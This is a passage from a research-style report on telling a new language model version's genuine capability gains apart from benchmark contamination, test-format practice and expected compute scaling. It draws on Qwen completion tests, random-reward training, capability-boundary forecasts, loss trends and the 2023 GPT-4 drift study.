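In Wu and colleagues' completion test, the tester cuts off a question partway, for example after 60% of its length, and has the model continue the text, choosing the most likely token at each step. The tester then counts how often the continuation matches the missing part exactly and how often it goes on to give the correct answer. One MATH-500 question asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. When Wu and colleagues cut the question off before 2²⁴ appeared, Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words, including the right number, and then the correct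 answer, 7. A model could not use mathematical skill to work out which number the question was going to use.

When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions. It also answered 53.6% of the questions correctly from the partial text. The table shows the share of questions that each model reproduced from the first 60%. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and LiveMathBench is a problem set that its makers update. The table uses its May 2025 version.

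| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 41.0% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 48.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

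The newer questions make the test convincing, because if Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it should have reproduced the endings of some 2025 questions too. Llama's 3.8% is a rough estimate of the share of MATH-500 questions whose endings can be guessed.

Like Qwen2.5, Qwen3 has memorized benchmark problems, and its larger base models have memorized more. Post-training hides most of this memorization. The finished Qwen3-14B reconstructs 7.4% of MATH-500, while its base model reconstructs 43.6%, presumably because post-training teaches a model to answer questions instead of continuing them. A tester who had only the finished model could easily conclude that it hadn't memorized the benchmark.

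A second team, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), reported similar results in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Given only the first 80% of each question, Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of MATH-500 correctly and none of AIME 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama, which is evidence against Qwen being better at completing questions in general.

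Alibaba had tried to prevent this contamination by removing training text that shared runs of words with test questions, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Such a filter can miss reworded, translated or reformatted questions. The completion test has a similar weakness, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. Although a high score is strong evidence of contamination, a low score doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, because the model may have learned from a paraphrase.

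### Which account is right?

Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score depends on the prompt. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6% of MATH-500 in the official chat format and 72.2% when given only the question. The 21.6-point difference is almost exactly what random rewards added in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. Most of the gain from random rewards was therefore probably not new ability, since the model could already score this well without the chat format. Training with correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, 6.3 points above the score with only the question.

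This shows how much the model gained, but not whether the chat format was suppressing skill or memory. Wu and colleagues argue that it was memory. They built a test of randomly generated arithmetic that no model could have seen, with expressions of up to 20 steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on it. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

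The result fits their account, but it fits the one by Shao and colleagues almost as well. If random rewards strengthen whatever a model is already confident about, they should do little on ten-step arithmetic, where the model is typically unsure of the digits. Besides being new, the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 because they contain no words and the team gave partial rewards for close answers.

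Competition problems written after the model's training are a fairer comparison. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and all the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each competition has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points and the comparison is imprecise, but the pattern favours Wu and colleagues.

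Chen and colleagues object that contamination cannot be the full explanation, because random rewards also helped models outside the Qwen-Math line. Their best example is a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, whose MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the training broke down. But they note that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on this benchmark, so the example doesn't rule contamination out. Their other example, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is more useful. It may also be contaminated but gained much less, which suggests that contamination alone is not enough.

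Later work has leaned towards memory as the explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network and describes it as a switch from reasoning to recall. Its argument is partly circular, because it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. In 2025, Shao and colleagues suggested that the training surfaced useful reasoning from pretraining, but their revised abstract of February 2026 describes large gains from random rewards that do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

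### What survives of Qwen's skill

Qwen's mathematical ability is real, though smaller than its scores on old benchmarks suggest. Given only the questions, Qwen2.5-7B solved 338 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 (67.6%). When shown the first 60% of each question, it could reproduce the rest for 106 of them. Even if it solved all 106 from memory, it solved at least 232 of the other 394, or 59%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct solved 43.6% of the whole set. The completion test can miss some memorised questions, so 59% is not a strict lower bound on what Qwen can solve without memorisation, but the difference between the two models is large.

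Results on newer questions support the same conclusion. Averaged over 16 attempts in the chat format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 10.6% of AIME 2025, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct solved almost none. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, where a memorised answer would be wrong. But when they rewrote the questions around a different story, the model stopped using code. It had learned a method that works on new numbers, but its use of that method depended partly on familiar wording.

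This dispute largely does not affect the work on Countdown. Those puzzles depend more on search than on mathematical knowledge, and the comparison between the two rewritten sets of web pages used a single Llama model.

### One size, one added corpus

Among these releases, the step from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the closest to a data refresh. Alibaba continued pretraining the general model on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics. The model's size stayed the same, and a trillion tokens on top of the original 18 trillion adds only about 6% to the compute, so the added text is the likely cause of any new capability.

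The added corpus seems to have given Qwen2.5-Math-7B the ability to work out a program's result without running it, or greatly improved that ability. Qwen2.5-7B also tends to answer in code, but does so badly. When Shao and colleagues made both models start their answers with Python, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 49.4% to 64.4%.

The memory of test questions grew as well. The general model rebuilt 21.2% of MATH-500 and the mathematical one 54.6%, so some of the 64.4% may be recall. The results that Wu and colleagues report for bare questions, averaged over 16 attempts, make this a serious worry:

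| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| AMC | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 18.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 7.8% | 9.5% |

The clearest gains are on the AMC and AIME 2024, both of which the models had partly memorised. The models differ little on the two newer tests, which have 130 questions between them and are both hard enough that a moderate gain could go unnoticed. After post-training, the mathematical model does lead on AIME 2025, 10.6% to 5.2%. An evaluator who used only the older competitions would still have credited the added corpus with more new skill than the evidence supports.

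### When a new version answers more questions

Models can improve between releases without a change in the pretraining corpus. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, a month later. Tu and colleagues compared the two on factual questions. V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while R1 left 81. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. A single overall score would not separate this gain in accuracy from the increase in questions answered.

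In another pair, the models differed in how often they answered but hardly in accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, and a version trained on R1's outputs left 76 unanswered. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was 17.4% and 17.5%, respectively.

The same problems affect tests of dangerous knowledge. If a new open model scores higher than its predecessor on a public set of biology or cybersecurity questions, it may have more knowledge, its training data may have included the questions, or it may refuse fewer of them. An evaluator can check for contamination with the completion test, preferably on the base model, and for the effect of refusals by comparing only the questions that both versions attempted. Using unpublished questions helps with contamination but not with refusals. Neither check would make a leaked set of questions useful again as a measure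 of skill, although a model that has memorised accurate answers about hazardous biology does have that knowledge.

### How many cases meet the definition?

No case so far can be shown to meet all five conditions for an unannounced capability that comes from data. The table lists the main obstacle for each case.

| Case | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Chess in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its data |
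| Cyber skill in Mythos Preview | Anthropic announced the skill, and its cause is unknown |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 at the same size | The compute doubled, and the older models already had the skills to some degree |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba built and announced the model for mathematics |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after random rewards | The original model did about as well with a different prompt |
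| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | DeepSeek announced the reasoning skill, which came from post-training |
| Llama with habit-rich web pages | The researchers chose the text to produce the effect |
| Models trained without hazardous biology | The researchers chose what to remove |

The condition on data remains the hardest one for commercial releases to meet. Researchers who control the corpus have trouble meeting the condition on announcement, because they have to decide what to add or remove and so know in advance which ability to look for. A team could avoid this by training two otherwise identical models on web crawls from successive years, without choosing a topic, and then searching for anything that only the second model can do.

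## How is a new ability told apart from expected progress and from practice on the test?

The fourth condition for an unannounced capability is that the difference in scale between two versions should not have predicted the ability. An evaluator can judge this only by comparing the new version's results with a forecast. For the Qwen models, dividing one training budget by another gave a rough idea of how much improvement to expect. Researchers can make better forecasts with results from thousands of models.

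### Forecasting a score from compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what benchmark score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Their answer is a capability boundary, a curve drawn so that 98% of the models built with a given amount of compute score at or below it. An average would describe mediocre post-training along with good post-training, and the single best score might be a fluke. The 98th percentile is a compromise between the two. The curve has this form:

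q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + bz), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, so it rises by 1 whenever compute grows tenfold. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The floor is y₀, L is the height of the rise above it, b sets how steep the rise is, and a sets where it happens. Since b cannot be negative, more compute never lowers the boundary.

An invented four-choice test has y₀ = 0.25, L = 0.5, a = −46 and b = 2. The boundary is 31% at 10²² arithmetic operations, 50% at 10²³, 69% at 10²⁴ and 74% at 10²⁵. A tenfold increase in operations raises the boundary by 19 percentage points in the middle of the curve and by 5 near the top.

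To find the real values, Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that closed in March 2025. They also tested about 2,400 more models themselves, released from April 2024 to March 2026. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about 2% of the scores end up above the curve.

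The team then checked whether old boundaries still held for new models. It divided the leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to the models from one period and compared it with those from the next. It measured coverage error, the share of new models at or below the old boundary minus the intended 98%.

Suppose 98% of 200 new models are expected to lie at or below the boundary, so 4 should exceed it. If 14 do, only 93% lie at or below it, and the coverage error is 93 − 98 = −5 percentage points. A clearly negative error means that the newer models perform better than the older ones did with the same compute.

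The table gives the estimated boundary at 10²⁴ operations, about a third more than Alibaba would have needed for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Did old boundaries hold for newer models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | yes, within 2 points |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | yes, within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 56% | yes, within 2 points |
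| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% | yes, within 2 points |
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 83% | less well |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition problems | 54% | no, newer models kept exceeding them |

A tolerance of 2 points is looser than it sounds, because an error of −2 points means that twice as many models exceeded the boundary as should have. The error can never exceed +2 points, however high the boundary is drawn, because no more than 100% of the models can lie below it. Even a flat line that ignores compute did fairly well, with an average calibration error of 3.6 points on the next period, against 2.2 for the S-curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a second measure, which penalises a boundary for being needlessly high, and that measure was also stable on the four steady benchmarks.

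For models of 13 billion parameters, the team estimates that the boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These figures compare models of equal size, not equal compute, and newer small models usually train on far more text. But forecasts that control for compute also failed in mathematics, mostly for the models with the largest compute budgets.

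An evaluator could use such a curve as an alarm, but 2% of ordinary models exceed it, so one new version above the line on one of many benchmarks is weak evidence of a new ability. The alarm would also miss a version that climbs from an average score to just under the line, even though that version may have gained a great deal. And the curve requires results from thousands of models on the same benchmark, which nobody had for chess in 2023.

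Unexpected gains in newer models, like those detected in mathematics, might come from better training methods, richer data, or practice for the test.

### Practice without cheating

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish such practice, which they call training on the test task, from contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions themselves. A model trained on the test task has seen similar material, such as thousands of four-option quiz questions on other subjects, but may never have seen a question from the benchmark. The researchers do not regard this as misconduct. Developers want models that answer questions, so they train them on questions and answers.

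A data refresh can easily make a training corpus better suited to a test, even if the developer copies nothing from the test. By late 2023 several developers were putting instruction data into pretraining, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their corpus to look more like question answering. Others, including Google for Gemma and Meta for Llama 3, tried different mixtures of text and kept those that led to good benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores every document in a web crawl by its similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10%, using a small classifier to limit the computation.

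To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after. Moving the dividing line by a few months made no important difference. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, and fitted this equation to the scores:

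A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. C is the pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The first term is zero until log C reaches the threshold c, so accuracy stays at the guessing level. Above the threshold, accuracy rises linearly with log C, with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead in accuracy of newer models over older ones with the same compute. θ would be zero if compute explained the whole difference between newer and older models.

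The newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material and tested them again. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, often rising from chance level, which eliminated the newer models' lead.

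This alone would not show that practice was the cause, so the team tried to produce the same lead artificially. They fine-tuned a copy of each older model on the practice material and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. Fine-tuning the copies and originals equally then removed this lead too.

The best experiment changed the test and left the models alone. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a cloze format. The model never sees the list of options, and the tester calculates how probable it finds each answer as a continuation of the question. In the multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. These are the gaps between newer and older models at equal compute, in points:

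| Test | Cloze format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. Memory of the questions is an unlikely explanation, since it should have helped in the cloze format too. The newer models had become better at picking a letter from a list but did not know noticeably more than older models with the same compute.

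Skill at multiple-choice questions is itself an ability, and it probably came from changes in the training data, but it is not the ability people thought they were measuring. If a new version gained 7 points on a multiple-choice biology test, an evaluator could easily report that it knew more biology when it had only become better at answering multiple-choice questions. Asking the same questions in a cloze format takes almost no extra work and would reveal the mistake.

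### Practice and sudden abilities

Practice also changes the scale at which an ability seems to appear. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After the models had trained on 64,000 practice questions, it began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less compute. Two versions of a small model could therefore differ in whether they score above chance only because one had more practice.

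Some abilities may seem to appear suddenly because of how testers score them. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many emergent abilities look abrupt because the metric gives no credit for partial success. Similarly, counting only chess games in which every move is legal hides steady improvement on single moves. They recommend smoother measures such as the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model assigns to each answer.

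Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that changing the metric did not always smooth out a sharp rise in scores. On multiple-choice MMLU, the rise was still sharp under the Brier score, but the cloze format made it much smoother even with ordinary accuracy. A sharp rise can therefore come from the metric or from the format of the task. Recording partial success is still useful where possible, as when AISI counted how many of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" each attempt completed. If one version completes 5 steps and the next completes 25, the model has changed a great deal, even though neither version finishes the attack.

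### Can equal training erase a real difference?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before the test. They compare unequal preparation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, more than 2,000 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not forbid altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Fine-tuning both versions on the same task data before comparing them can hide a new ability. Suppose an older version cannot play chess and a newer one can, because its developer added chess games to the corpus. If a tester fine-tunes both on five million games, the difference disappears, and the tester concludes that the newer version only had more practice. That is true in a sense, but it misses the fact that only the newer version could play chess on the day it was released.

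This objection does not affect the MMLU result much, because the cloze format closed the gap without any training. It matters more for GSM8K, where the equation shows a 19-point lead that disappears after three passes through 200 million tokens of worked mathematics, and no change of format confirms that the lead was superficial. Gandhi and colleagues needed only 8.3 million tokens of rewritten web pages to make a Llama model learn like Qwen. The older models trained on 24 times as much text per pass, and that text was much closer to the test, so they may well have learned some mathematics.

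Practice is hard to separate from learning here, because someone who has worked through several hundred thousand word problems has learned to solve word problems. It is more useful to test how far the skill carries over. If the newer model is also better at a different kind of mathematics, presented in a different way, it has gained something more general than familiarity with GSM8K. If it improves only on problems that look like the practice material, the gain is narrow, though it may still be real.

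Evaluators can reduce the danger by choosing practice material that shares the test's format but not its subject. To compare two versions on biology, for example, they could fine-tune both on multiple-choice questions about history and law. The HellaSwag results partly support this, because the lead there vanished after practice on a general collection of multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the material has to resemble the task but need not closely resemble the test set.

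Evaluators could also measure how much practice the older version needs to show the ability, since a hidden ability, like GPT-4o's chess, returns after a few examples, while an absent one has to be learned. Reporting the score at several points during fine-tuning would therefore be more informative than reporting only the final score.

### Train-before-test

A larger study took the idea from comparing generations to comparing models in general. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks. They tested each model as it was and again after fine-tuning it on the training set of the benchmark in question, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. (This is Guanhua Zhang. Hanlin Zhang led the work on capability boundaries.)

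Without fine-tuning, the benchmarks ranked the models quite differently. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.52 over all pairs of benchmarks. Leaving ties aside, this means that two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. After fine-tuning, the average tau rose to 0.76, or the same order about 88% of the time. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs.

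Fine-tuning also made the models' scores follow a much simpler pattern. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across all the models, and for 93% within one family. A base model's loss before fine-tuning predicted how well it would do afterwards. The team calls a model's performance after equal preparation "model potential" and suggests that much of the other variation in scores reflects how much practice each model has had with particular tasks.

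Giving every model the same training before the test is very useful for choosing a model to adapt to a new purpose, but it is nearly the opposite of what is needed to find an ability that came from new data. New chess games in a corpus would make one version unusually good at one task, and equal preparation is designed to remove such irregularities. The study used 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice tests of language, reasoning and general knowledge. On these, the irregularities mostly disappear once every model has had the same training, but this does not show that models have no isolated abilities.

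Whether a model's potential or its performance without further training matters more depends on how people will use it. Customers can use a closed model only in the form the company offers, so its performance without further training matters more. Anyone can fine-tune an open model. If a day of cheap training brings the older open version up to the newer one's level in a dangerous skill, the newer version adds little to what a competent attacker could already do. It may still add a lot for attackers who lack the training data or the expertise. A careful evaluator would report scores from both before and after the extra training.

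The method also needs training data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and no such collection exists for something like AISI's cyber ranges. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a partial solution that replaces the labelled training set with reinforcement learning at test time. On GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark, this brought model rankings into much closer agreement, as ordinary fine-tuning does. It is still a form of training, though, so it could still teach the older version the skill.

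### Questions written after the release

A simpler precaution is to test both versions on questions written after both were trained, without letting either look up the answers online. Neither version can then have memorised the questions. This is why the completion test on Qwen used newer competitions for comparison.

New questions do not remove the advantage of practice. The AIME mathematics competition changes its questions every year but keeps its format of fifteen problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. A model that has trained on decades of past competitions is well prepared for the next one, and some new problems closely resemble old ones. The difficulty also varies from year to year, so a tester should give both versions of a model the same new questions instead of comparing their scores on different years' papers.

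Zhang and colleagues used the date of a competition to look for signs of contamination across many models at once. The questions of AIME 2025 became public in early February 2025. If they had leaked into training data, models released after 6 February should do better on them than their general mathematical skill would suggest. The team used MATH-500 as the measure of general skill and fitted the following equation:

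logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γ · (1 if released after 6 February 2025, otherwise 0)

The logit of a score p, log(p / (1 − p)), stretches out the differences near 0 and 100%, where scores bunch together. A positive γ would mean that the later models have an unexplained advantage on AIME 2025. Across 90 models, the estimated γ was positive, but the p-value was 0.15, so a shift at least this large would turn up about 15% of the time if the later models had no real advantage. The team found no clear evidence of inflated scores but does not rule out a modest effect.

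The test probably misses some contamination. A model released in March 2025 may have training text that ends in 2024, but the equation still counts it as exposed, which dilutes any effect. MATH-500 is also a poor baseline, because every model in the comparison came out after its questions were published. Some Qwen models had memorised a good deal of it. If the later models had memorised more of it than the earlier ones, the equation would predict too high a score for them on AIME 2025, and γ would come out too low.

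A null result here is also not evidence against practice. If the later models had trained on more competition problems of every kind, they would do better on both tests, and γ could be zero.

### Forecasts go out of date

A forecast based on compute assumes that developers will keep getting about as much from each unit of compute as before. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how an innovation such as better data filtering shifts the whole curve of performance against compute, so a model needs less compute to reach the same level. "Effective compute" is the actual compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

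Much of the gain seems to come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two to separate their effects. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

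A version trained on a better corpus should therefore beat a forecast made from compute alone, even if it has no new ability. The size of that margin is uncertain. Patel and Han's largest models used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the table of capability boundaries, and they suspect that data quality matters less for large models. They also measured progress with ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Given the experiments on ARC and HellaSwag, some of the factor of 12 may come from practice with the format.

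The forecaster can correct for better data by using effective compute, but only with an estimate of the gain that doesn't come from the new version's own scores. Otherwise the forecast will match the result automatically. Zhang and colleagues recommend fitting a new capability boundary when new models exceed the old one. This is sensible for planning a budget, but it also makes the next version look normal, so an evaluator should keep the old forecasts and record when they failed.

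Whether progress looks faster than expected also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found that three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. For the fourth, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2, a single straight line was the best fit. Epoch AI suggests that this benchmark, which allows only five submissions and no outside tools, may differ from the tasks that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. A forecaster could have been right about one measure and wrong about the others for the same models.

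### Why a forecast of loss does not name the skill

Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and can also be expressed as perplexity, avoids some of these problems. It has no multiple-choice format and does not reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use loss to set common safety standards.

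In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. All the models were measured on the same private text from OpenAI's own code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Over the following nine months, loss would have fallen by less than 0.02 if the earlier trend had continued, but at the new rate it fell by about 0.12.

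Every OpenAI base model since then has been a surprise by the standard of the old forecast. One ordinary explanation, which LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the old line was unusually flat and therefore a poor baseline. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits the test text is small, but he doubts that this accounts for the acceleration.

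The training data may also have changed. The test text is code, so if a developer added more code to the training data, the loss would fall faster than the model's general ability improved. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, examined this with 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection were strongly correlated, and all three predicted the models' overall capability about equally well. This offers some reassurance about the measure, but the models came from other companies, so the result cannot show what OpenAI changed.

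Even a perfect forecast of loss would miss abilities gained in post-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their overall capability scores as 127 and 149. Ivanov also found that, among open models with equal loss, the score on Epoch AI's index of general capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall.

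Loss is also an average, so a model can learn a skill without changing it noticeably. In the invented example of a model that learns chess from one token in 10,000, the average loss fell by 0.0002. That is about three days of progress at OpenAI's old rate and half a day at the new one. The drop would probably be even smaller if the test text were OpenAI's code, where chess rarely comes up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked about OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Such a prediction requires a second curve, relating loss to success at a particular task, fitted to earlier models that sometimes succeed at it. If every earlier model lacks the ability, all the points lie at zero, and a curve that is about to rise fits them just as well as one that stays flat.

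## What can a fixed set of repeated tests catch?

Forecasting does not reveal which skill a new version will gain, so evaluators also give every version the same tests and compare the results. This fixed set of tests is called a regression suite. The idea comes from software engineering, where fixing one part of a program often breaks another, so programmers rerun their old tests after each change. The textbook chapter *Test Selection, Minimization, and Prioritization for Regression Testing* explains that to regress is to return to an earlier and usually worse state. According to the survey *Regression testing minimization, selection and prioritization*, the purpose of such testing is to provide confidence that changes have not harmed what the software already did.

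A test suite built to check that existing abilities still work can detect losses. The tests for a payroll program are calculations it already gets right, so any failure points to a fault. If an evaluator builds a suite for a language model in the same way, from 500 tasks that the old version solves, the new version can at best equal the old score. If the new version had also learned chess, its score would not show it.

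### Building a suite that registers gains

A suite can detect gains only if it includes tasks that the old version fails. These tasks look like a waste of money while every version scores zero on them, and a team trimming its suite would be tempted to delete them first.

A tester who keeps only the tasks an old version failed can mistake chance successes for new skills. Suppose there are 200 tasks, and the old version has a one in ten chance of solving each. In a single round it fails about 180. If the tester gives those 180 to an exact copy of the same model, the copy will solve about 18, which look like 18 new skills. The tester should therefore run the old version again on the same tasks as the new one and compare only the results of those runs.

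Long tasks should give partial credit, as AISI's cyber ranges do, and the questions should be kept private so that they don't end up in training data. This is hard with a closed model, because every test sends the questions to the developer's servers.

What a fixed set of tests can catch depends mostly on which skills it covers. Popular benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, programming and science, where developers are already trying to improve their models and gains are expected. To catch unexpected gains, the set should also cover skills that developers are less likely to target, such as chess notation, Morse code, knitting patterns and minor languages. Twenty questions on each may be enough, because a new ability usually changes the score a lot. If the old version answers none of the 20 correctly and the new one answers 10, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

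The tester should run both versions under several elicitation settings: as a chat and as plain text continuation, with and without step-by-step reasoning, with and without tools, and on small and large budgets. A suite run under only one setting can miss an ability, as chat tests largely did with chess in OpenAI's models.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known early comparison of this kind tested two models that OpenAI had updated without renaming. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. These are some of the results in the revised paper:

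| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Code that passes its tests exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
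| Opinion questions the model agreed to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

The coding result shows that many readers were too quick to conclude that GPT-4 had got worse. The prompt asked for code and nothing else, but the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which made it fail to run. When the researchers stripped the marks from the same answers, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June instead of falling by 42 points. The fall is real for a programmer whose software runs the output directly, but it reflects a change in following instructions and doesn't measure programming skill.

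In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers in the primality test were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, the figures that Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, then tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. On their account, both versions were guessing, and accuracy fell only because the usual guess had changed from prime to composite.

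Chen, Zaharia and Zou responded by adding 500 composite numbers, and the March version got about 70% of these right, which is better than guessing. The two findings are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. Roughly two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range are divisible by 2 or 5, which can be seen from the last digit. A model that checked the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would score about the same as the March version. The June version usually skipped the working and gave a one-word answer, even when asked to think step by step. Its replies averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 for the March version.

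The jump from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that combine several facts may not reflect a new skill, though it looks like the sort of gain a suite should flag. GPT-4 was working inside an agent program, which can use a reply only if it recognises the reply's form. The 1.2% score could as easily come from replies the program couldn't read as from missing skill, and a tester would have to read the transcripts to know.

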